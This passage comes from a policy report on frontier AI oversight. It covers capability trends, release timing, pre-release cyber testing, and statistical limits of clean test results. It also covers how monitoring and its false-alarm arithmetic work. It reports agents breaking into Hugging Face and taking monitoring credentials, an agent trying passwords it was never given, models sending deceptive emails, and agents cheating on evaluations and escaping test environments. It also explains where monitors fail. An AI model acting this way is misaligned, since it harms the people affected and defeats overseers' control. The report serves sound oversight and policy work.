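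The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. The two slower estimates here come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, whole period since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.8 | 7 times |
| January 2026, since 2023 only | 130.8 days | 4.2 | 18 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times |

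Even the slowest of these trends would leave a rule far behind the models it was written for, so the argument doesn't depend on the latest figure. The doubling time also seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error either way would put the 18-month factor between about 23 and 47. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

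The factor of 32 is five doublings, which are closer to five equal steps in difficulty than to a 32-fold gain in ability. Each doubling adds a roughly equal amount of difficulty, except between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises in that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

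The time horizon suggests how quickly the assumptions behind a rule about models' abilities may go out of date, but it does not measure danger. The hospital's supply agent needed only a few minutes and a working password to damage patient records. A model that could work unaided for a week could not have damaged them without access.

Rules that specify a number go out of date fastest. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework stays current longer because the company keeps revising the framework. Anthropic put four versions of its voluntary policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, which is faster than any legislature works. However, a company can also loosen the standard it has to meet. SB 53 requires it to publish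 and justify the change, but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

### The case for letting companies choose the date

Delaying a release also delays the evidence that only release can produce. A rule that delayed every release by an extra six months but didn't restrict internal use would give developers six more months to use each model while almost no one else could. People who worry that companies don't disclose what they know therefore have a reason to be cautious about such a rule.

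Delay also withholds benefits, since a hospital that waits a year for a safer agent goes without the agent's help for that year. In computer security, earlier access may even prevent harm. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's argument for releasing the model, which was that it was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders could use it to repair their systems first, and OpenAI thought this opportunity might shrink as models got better at attacking. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the release, and defenders benefit only if they make the repairs. But Hugging Face's experience in July supports part of the argument, because the safeguards on commercial models hindered its investigation.

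Early rules can also lock in the wrong standards. Anthropic set its capability thresholds in 2023, with full knowledge of its own models, and by 2026 found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could correct the mistake by publishing a new version, but a state that had copied the thresholds into law would have had to pass another act. This is a strong objection to writing detailed thresholds in advance, but a weaker one to a duty to report, because reports give later lawmakers information to work from, as Ziosi and colleagues argue.

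Companies do not always set release dates alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, the company opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. A government can therefore slow a release by asking, at least when the company has told it what is coming and is willing to agree. OpenAI still expected to make the models generally available within weeks.

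That restriction limited which customers could buy the model and did not cover OpenAI's own tests. About two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face from inside those tests.

### Hazards that arrive before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had described this weakness in release-based safety rules a year and a half earlier. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it in secret, and an agent can pursue a goal nobody intended while the company is still training it. A test just before launch comes too late for all three. METR accepted that testing before release suits some other hazards, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, just as crash tests suit cars, which mainly endanger the people who will use them. After the July intrusion, Axios quoted a post by Marius Hobbhahn, head of the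 testing organisation Apollo Research, in which he wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Any hazard in the model had therefore existed for at least six weeks when Anthropic told the public about it. A regulator whose timetable follows releases may never get to a research model that a company doesn't release.

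### What should start the regulator's clock

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want transparency laws to focus less on releases and more on models that the public cannot yet use. This change would strengthen the case for regular reports, because there may be no launch to trigger a report. They also cite an argument from METR and similar organisations that regular reporting saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

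A fixed reporting schedule can still miss the period before a model's release. Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its release. If a developer reports every 13 weeks, and the start of internal use is unrelated to the reporting dates, the chance that a report falls within a given six-week period is 6 in 13, or a little under half. With monthly reports, at least one would always fall within the six weeks, but they would take up more of the safety staff's attention. The value of a report also depends on the assessment behind it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule specifies what an assessment must contain, the company has an incentive to assess little.

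The duty could also start when a company begins using a much more capable model internally. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that the developer then write a risk report and argue why that use is safe. Anthropic's policy already combines this kind of trigger with a fixed schedule. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it releases in between. If it decides that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it will also explain publicly, within 30 days of that decision, how the model changes its risk analysis.

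| What starts the duty | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release | SB 53's transparency reports | Models that stay inside the company |
| A fixed calendar | SB 53's three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk | Models that enter internal use and reach the public between two reports |
| Internal use of a riskier model | Anthropic's 30-day promise | Models whose risk the company underestimates |

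These duties work better together. A report at release serves customers and researchers, who have little use for it before they can get the model. Regular reports reveal gradual changes, such as a company widening its agents' permissions. Of the three, a notice at the start of internal use would have been the most likely to alert officials to OpenAI's research model before July, because the model had no release date and a quarterly report might have come just too early to mention it. Such a notice is also the hardest duty to put into law, because someone has to define when a model is different enough to need one, and if the developer decides that, the developer is again choosing the date.

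## Testing models before release

Evaluators test a model before release to find its hazards before customers do. They give it tasks that resemble a harmful use, such as breaking into a practice network, and the results inform the decision to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. A test programme has five steps: choosing the hazards, getting access to the model, drawing out its full ability, comparing the result with a threshold, and deciding what to do.

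### From choosing a hazard to making a decision

Testers mostly find what they look for. Each hazard needs its own tasks and specialists, so a small office can cover only a few. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, made voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These priorities are sensible because the possible harm is so large, but the hospital's supply agent could pass all three kinds of test. Any competent model can type in a password, and the agent's hazard was its tendency to try passwords it had no permission to use.

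The easiest access for a developer to give testers is the same access customers get, to a model with its safeguards on. But if that model fails to carry out an attack, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the safeguards stopped it. To find out, they need the developer to supply a version without safeguards, which both sides must guard more carefully. Testers who suspect that a model is hiding something also need to see its training history and internal records, which companies are most reluctant to share.

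Measuring a model's full ability takes a lot of computing, because a model that fails in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the usual computing limits changed the measured ability of agents and even how fast the leading models appeared to improve. In one set of tests this spring, the institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt. For three older models, it averaged 15 runs with a limit of 10 million tokens but only 5 with a limit of 100 million. A long run costs about as much as ten short ones, so a tester with a fixed budget must choose between finding the most a model can do and finding how reliably it can do it.

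A threshold is most useful if the developer sets it before seeing the results. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Applying the first criterion still requires a judgment about how many systems count as "many".

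Numerical scores leave less to judgement but can be hard to turn into rules. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of easy security challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the elite ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% in the first three grades. Astra was clearly stronger, but it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol scored about the same on all three grades. A rule that treats a model as dangerous once it masters the medium grade would rely on what people find difficult, which only partly matched how these models performed.

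Companies usually have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. In August OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level from its preliminary tests of Astra, so it strengthened the model's safeguards and security. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI would limit the release. During one test Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI also tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and Sol refused 59%.

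According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation even before release, which checks a model for unwanted behaviour and can block its internal use. OpenAI runs this evaluation itself, but it is aimed at the right problem, since the July intrusion began inside the company.

### Government testing in the United States and Britain

The current US arrangement comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which may build on CAISI's existing work. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other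 trusted partners. This period ends when the first of those partners gets the model, which may be well before the public does.

The length was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The details might be in the framework that officials drew up with the companies. The administration completed the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other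 governments. The second question matters a good deal to the British institute, which depends on American companies for access.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and the company's own employees have limited access.

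Testing a nearly finished model produces results that apply to what customers will get. But it leaves little time for repairs, and the company may already have used earlier versions for months. The limits on employees' access would reduce the risk from internal use only during the review. The review would not cover a research model that the company never plans to release, like the one behind most of the July intrusion.

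There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdens on industry, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints are plausible as long as outsiders can't read its terms.

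The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This omission is strange because a developer can't recall such a model after release. Testing closed models still gives some warning of what open ones will be able to do. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that these figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

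Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and in its first two years or so it studied more than 30 frontier systems. It is a research organisation inside a government department and works with Anthropic and OpenAI through voluntary collaborations. No statute guarantees it a testing period or lets it stop a release. It responds to a bad result mainly by telling the developer, the government and often the public.

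### The Zero Energy test

The British institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt across all ten. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

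The hardest range is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Its builders did not plant a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model had to discover an unintended weakness, rather than find a route the designers had hidden, in a network whose design had already gone through a security review, according to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

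GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so cost would deter hardly any attackers.

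The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But Sol's failures suggest the range was not simply easy, and going from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a much stronger one within eight months is a large change.

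This was only partly an early detection. The institute published the result on December 1, but GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, according to the blogger Qiaeru (2026). OpenAI had said in August that the model might be at the Critical level, so the institute independently confirmed and measured a hazard that the developer already suspected. Even so, the speed of progress surprised the institute, according to an AFP story in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The practical effect of the bad result was a warning to potential victims. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

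### How much a clean result can rule out

A successful attack proves that a model can do something. A series of tests in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret.

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in a fraction p of its conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations contain no such advice is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%, so the largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so if none of the n conversations contains dangerous advice, the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

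| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a developer with 10,000 clean trials can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, and lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. That may be affordable for short conversations, but it soon becomes too expensive for long tasks. At the median price, 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 and only bring the bound down to 1%.

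The same reasoning applies when a model fails to do something dangerous. If a model tried to break into a network 12 times and failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. (The 3/n approximation gives 25%, but the exact formula is better with so few trials.) An attacker who made ten independent attempts at a 22% success rate would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

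The trials also have to be independent. If evaluators ask 100 questions 100 times each, they get 10,000 answers. But if the model always treats the same question the same way, they have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. Similarly, when a developer fixes a failure and repeats the test that exposed it, a clean result shows only that the repair worked on that test. OpenAI does this to make sure Astra still resists tricks from earlier testing periods. These retests are worthwhile, but they don't estimate how many new tricks would succeed.

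### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/n bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the hospital had tried its supply agent on 10,000 orders while the ordering system was running normally. The agent would have passed every time, because it looked for passwords only when a system denied it access. The hospital could have been confident about ordinary orders without learning anything about how the agent behaves during an outage.

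Attackers make the mismatch worse because they choose their requests. If one trick in a thousand works, an attacker who finds it will reuse and share it, so the failure rate in use can be much higher than the average over a test set. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is therefore good evidence that it resists more of the tested tricks than Sol does, but a poor guide to how often determined attackers will succeed.

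A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. These findings don't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it had learned.

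Scores can also be too high. The institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that obtains the answer hasn't shown that it could do the task. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain answers. Cyber ranges without active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts probably also overstate what a model could do to a well-defended company. Tight caps on computing understate it, but these errors may not cancel out.

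Making tests more realistic can create new risks, so testers need some of the same containment as developers. In July the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cyber evaluations and turned off key safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

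### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A launch test examines one model at one moment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead studied how the whole company was using its models, to find out how much AI was speeding up its own research and development (R&D). If models improve their successors quickly enough, dangerous abilities could appear faster than people can test for them.

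The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

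METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was an index of scores on many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The conclusion that progress sped up is therefore fairly well supported, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

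No test of a single finished model could have produced this estimate, because it depends on how the company works. METR could also check what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as large but still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to 2.

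In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the same section of the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Repeat reviews let an evaluator check whether the company has addressed earlier criticisms.

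| | US review before release | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A nearly finished model | The company's research and its use of AI |
| Time | Up to 30 days | A little over 11 weeks |
| Access | The model, in a secure environment | Internal data, documents and staff |
| What others learn | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit | Published conclusions, with much of the evidence missing |
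| Can the company decline? | Yes | Yes |

METR's work took about 28 person-weeks. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Doing work on this scale at all five companies twice a year would take about six full-time people, which a government could easily afford if it could recruit them. A bigger weakness is that this kind of assessment is slow. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later, so regular assessments like this can't replace a quick test when a new model appears.

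The published assessment also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed this evidence as confidential information that it said could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

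Britain's Parliament can't check METR's work either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the report and the basis for its redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Anthropic's concern about rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that could read it in confidence, as US officials are supposed to do with the models they review under the June order.

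## Monitoring models in use

Monitoring could have caught the hospital's supply agent on the night the ordering system went down, though no test on ordinary orders would have exposed it. Monitoring means watching what a model does in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) explain in a report for NIST that monitoring after release is used to check that a system works reliably in real conditions and to track unforeseen outputs and gradual changes in behaviour. They say that best practices, tested methods and even the terminology are still at an early stage, so a company that wants to monitor well has no settled standard to follow.

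### From a record to a stopped agent

Monitoring starts with an activity record. For a chatbot, the text of the conversation may be enough, but an agent's record also needs the commands it ran, the files it opened, the systems it contacted and the accounts it used. At the hospital, a good record would show that the ordering system refused the agent access, and that the agent then opened an old spreadsheet and tried an administrator's password on the patient-records system. If the record left out the spreadsheet, the failed login would look like a typing error.

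Software then searches the records and flags suspicious ones. Simple rules work for anything a person can specify in advance, such as a login to a system unrelated to the agent's task. For behaviour that is harder to specify, companies use another AI model to read and judge the records. A human reviewer decides whether each flag is a false alarm. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the agent, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

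Human review is often too slow to be the only defence. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier, the software that screens a model's outputs, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one. Agents need limits that work without a person, such as a list of permitted websites, a cap on spending or an automatic pause when the agent uses a password that nobody gave it. A mistaken pause does little harm, so weak evidence can justify one, but a person should decide whether to close a customer's account or call the police.

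Finally, outsiders need a way to report trouble. The hospital's IT staff might notice the failed login and want to ask the developer whether its agent was responsible. Someone at the developer has to read their message and match it to the right record, so an email address alone is not enough.

Internal use is in some ways easier to monitor than public use. The developer controls both the model and the computers it runs on, so it can record almost everything, and few of the records belong to customers. But agents used internally often have wide permissions and work for hours without supervision. After release, the developer sees what passes through its own servers, but logs from a customer's systems, such as a hospital's patient-records system, stay with the customer.

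### The federal checklist

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 16, 2026) is the most detailed official checklist for monitoring models in use. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and the agencies say some may also suit businesses that deploy such agents. Four of the practices cover preparation and detection.

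| Practice | What it involves | A 2026 case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, restrict their network access and contact with one another, and build a fast way to stop them | Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia test did not forbid submitting forms |
| Readiness of staff | Define warning signs and levels of severity, run drills, open a channel for outside reports and work with external auditors | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June alert and let the run continue |
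| Monitoring for unexpected activity | Look for actions outside the agent's task | A model filed real visa applications for months before anyone noticed |
| Validating and securing monitors | Check that the monitors work and protect them from interference | OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool |

Agents may, for example, contact systems they have no permission to use, move sensitive data, or exploit a vulnerability to break in (NSA, 2026). The Philadelphia tip and the visa applications involved no break-in, so a monitor designed to detect only hacking would have missed both.

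The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration errors and vulnerabilities. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI disclosed that such an error by the testing firm Irregular had let its agents connect to the internet, a week after Anthropic reported a similar incident. The agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. With both in place, one wrong setting in the test environment is less likely to give an agent unrestricted internet access.

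Companies should also write down in advance how they will respond to particular events, and automate the response. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop any run with an unauthorised channel between agents, its on-call staff would not have needed to judge in June how serious the message board was. Such a rule will sometimes stop a harmless run. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies also want senior executives, once briefed on the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

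### Nine true alerts among ten thousand false ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 10 million daily sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real, because ordinary sessions outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one.

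If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's alerts take about 834 hours, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every 12 working days. Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive, and their error rate would probably rise.

A second check can remove most of this work. Suppose another monitor of the same quality examines only the flagged sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It keeps about 8 of the 9 true alerts (0.9 × 9) and 10 of the 10,000 false ones (0.001 × 10,000). Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, and one person can review them all in an hour and a half. However, the company misses about two dangerous sessions a day instead of one.

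But the monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent. The 10,000 false alarms are the ordinary sessions that look most dangerous, such as those of a nurse asking about lethal doses or a security engineer attacking their own company's network. Another monitor is likely to flag many of the same sessions. If it wrongly flags even 10% of them, instead of 0.1%, 1,000 false alerts remain.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Review time |
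|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 834 hours |
| Second check, independent mistakes | 8 | 10 | 1.5 hours |
| Second check repeats 10% of the false alarms | 8 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| Second check makes exactly the same mistakes | 9 | 10,000 | 834 hours |

Monitors built on models with similar training may also miss the same things, and if the activity record leaves out the spreadsheet, no monitor that reads only that record will find it. A company therefore needs a check that uses different evidence, such as the patient-records system's own login history, or a review by a person who has not seen the monitors' results, rather than more monitors of the same kind. It can also measure how much two monitors' mistakes overlap by running both on the same sample of sessions.

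Current practice gives little reason to assume independence. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that when frontier companies test their models, they now leave nearly all the monitoring to other AI systems because there is so much data to examine. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone, and experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI. But people can't read ten million sessions a day, so they have to choose which few to read.

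How likely an alert is to be true depends on where it comes from. In a July evaluation by the British AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The monitor in the example would have flagged 9 of those 10 runs and probably none of the other 112. False alarms would be more common in practice because permitted hacking looks much like forbidden hacking. But even if the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable runs, it would raise about 11 false alerts and 9 true ones.

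The AI Security Institute did the 10 runs with safety filters off, so they are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in public use. They do suggest that a company's response to an alert should depend on where it occurs. An alert during a high-risk test is reason enough to stop the run at once, but when the same alert comes from a customer's session, the company should usually check further before acting.

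### Who checks the monitors

The example assumes that the monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions, but a real company has to measure that rate. It can't do this by reading ordinary sessions at random. If there were one missed case among nearly ten million unflagged sessions, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The companies also don't seem to know how much they missed in 2026. CyberScoop reports that many of their own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. Anthropic's search of its transcripts was huge, but it could cover only the company's own records.

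A better way to measure how many hazards a monitor catches is to plant sessions with staged hazards among the real ones. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 staged cases, its true catch rate for cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. But staff can stage only the hazards they have thought of.

Drills test the people as well as the software. The agencies recommend practising detection, response, recovery and reporting. Kathy Hsu's FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), argues for exercises in cybersecurity generally because a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. Coordination failed at OpenAI when the leaders handling the July response did not know what their own staff had already found. A drill that ran from a staged first alert to the decision to restart might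 have exposed the problem.

Someone also has to check that the records are arriving. A monitor that stops receiving data raises no alerts, so its failure can be mistaken for a lack of incidents. In August, CISA published a guide to logging, mainly for federal agencies, that includes a self-assessment. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the self-assessment covers whether the logs are usable and timely and whether the organisation can detect when its logging has got worse. An AI developer could apply the same checks to its transcripts. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed a whole batch of transcripts.

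A company that marks its own drills has an incentive to make them easy, which is the main argument for outside audits. The agencies encourage companies to use external auditors, but people disagree about who is qualified. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Those firms know how to check logs and access controls, but METR and Redwood have more experience with models that may hide their behaviour. OpenAI used both kinds of investigator after the July intrusion, and both could also take part in an audit of monitoring.

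So far, developers choose whether to have such audits. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Annual audits are too infrequent to catch a broken monitor quickly, because a fault that appears at a random point in the year will last six months on average before the next audit. The auditor can do more good by checking that the company tests its monitors every week and repairs any faults it finds.

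Auditors will also need standards to audit against. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. When NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report that November, it still listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. If that work is unfinished in 2028, an auditor may be able to confirm that a company followed its own procedure but not that the procedure was good enough.

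### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

People tell models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. If a company stores all of this for safety reasons, outsiders may steal it, the company's own staff may misuse it, and a government may later demand it for some other purpose. Users who expect this may withhold such details or move to a service that records less.

Companies can reduce these risks without giving up monitoring. Software can read sessions first, so that people see only the few it flags. Reviewers can work without names or account details until they need them, and the company can log which employee opened which session. It can also delete ordinary conversations soon and keep flagged ones longer. Users still bear some risk, because these measures don't protect conversations that a thief takes before they are deleted.

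Some incidents come to light only after a short retention period would have ended. If Anthropic had deleted every record after 30 days, it could not have found the January break-in in August, and it would have lost the transcript of the Philadelphia tip, which it noticed only after about ten weeks. Both happened during tests, whose transcripts should contain little customer data. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to keep records of tests and internal use for a year or more, but set a much shorter period for customers' conversations.

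Storing sessions would probably cost less than having people review alerts. Suppose each of the ten million daily sessions takes up 100 kilobytes. A year of sessions would fill 365 terabytes, which would cost $7,300 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Long agent sessions might be a hundred times larger, which would raise the cost to $730,000 a month. Paying people $50 an hour to review 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $15 million a year, so poor monitors are expensive mainly because they waste reviewers' time. Running an AI model over every session would add computing costs.

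A large developer can afford these sums, but a small one might not. Having fewer sessions lowers a small developer's storage and review costs, but not the cost of building the system. Regulators can respond by requiring the fullest records only where agents have wide permissions or a mistake could do serious damage. The hospital would need a detailed record of an agent that can log in to other systems, but not of a chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours.

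### What governments can see without company records

A government with no right to a developer's records can still learn something from public sources. The AI Security Institute wanted to know what people use agents for, but little public data existed. Its study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein) examined 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent tool is software that lets a model do something outside the conversation, such as read a database or send an email. The study found the tools by monitoring public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

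Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* describes research that sorted agents' tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something. Most of the activity was in software development, but agents were increasingly using action tools. These findings are useful to a regulator because a mistake by an agent with an action tool can alter a file or move money before anyone has read its answer.

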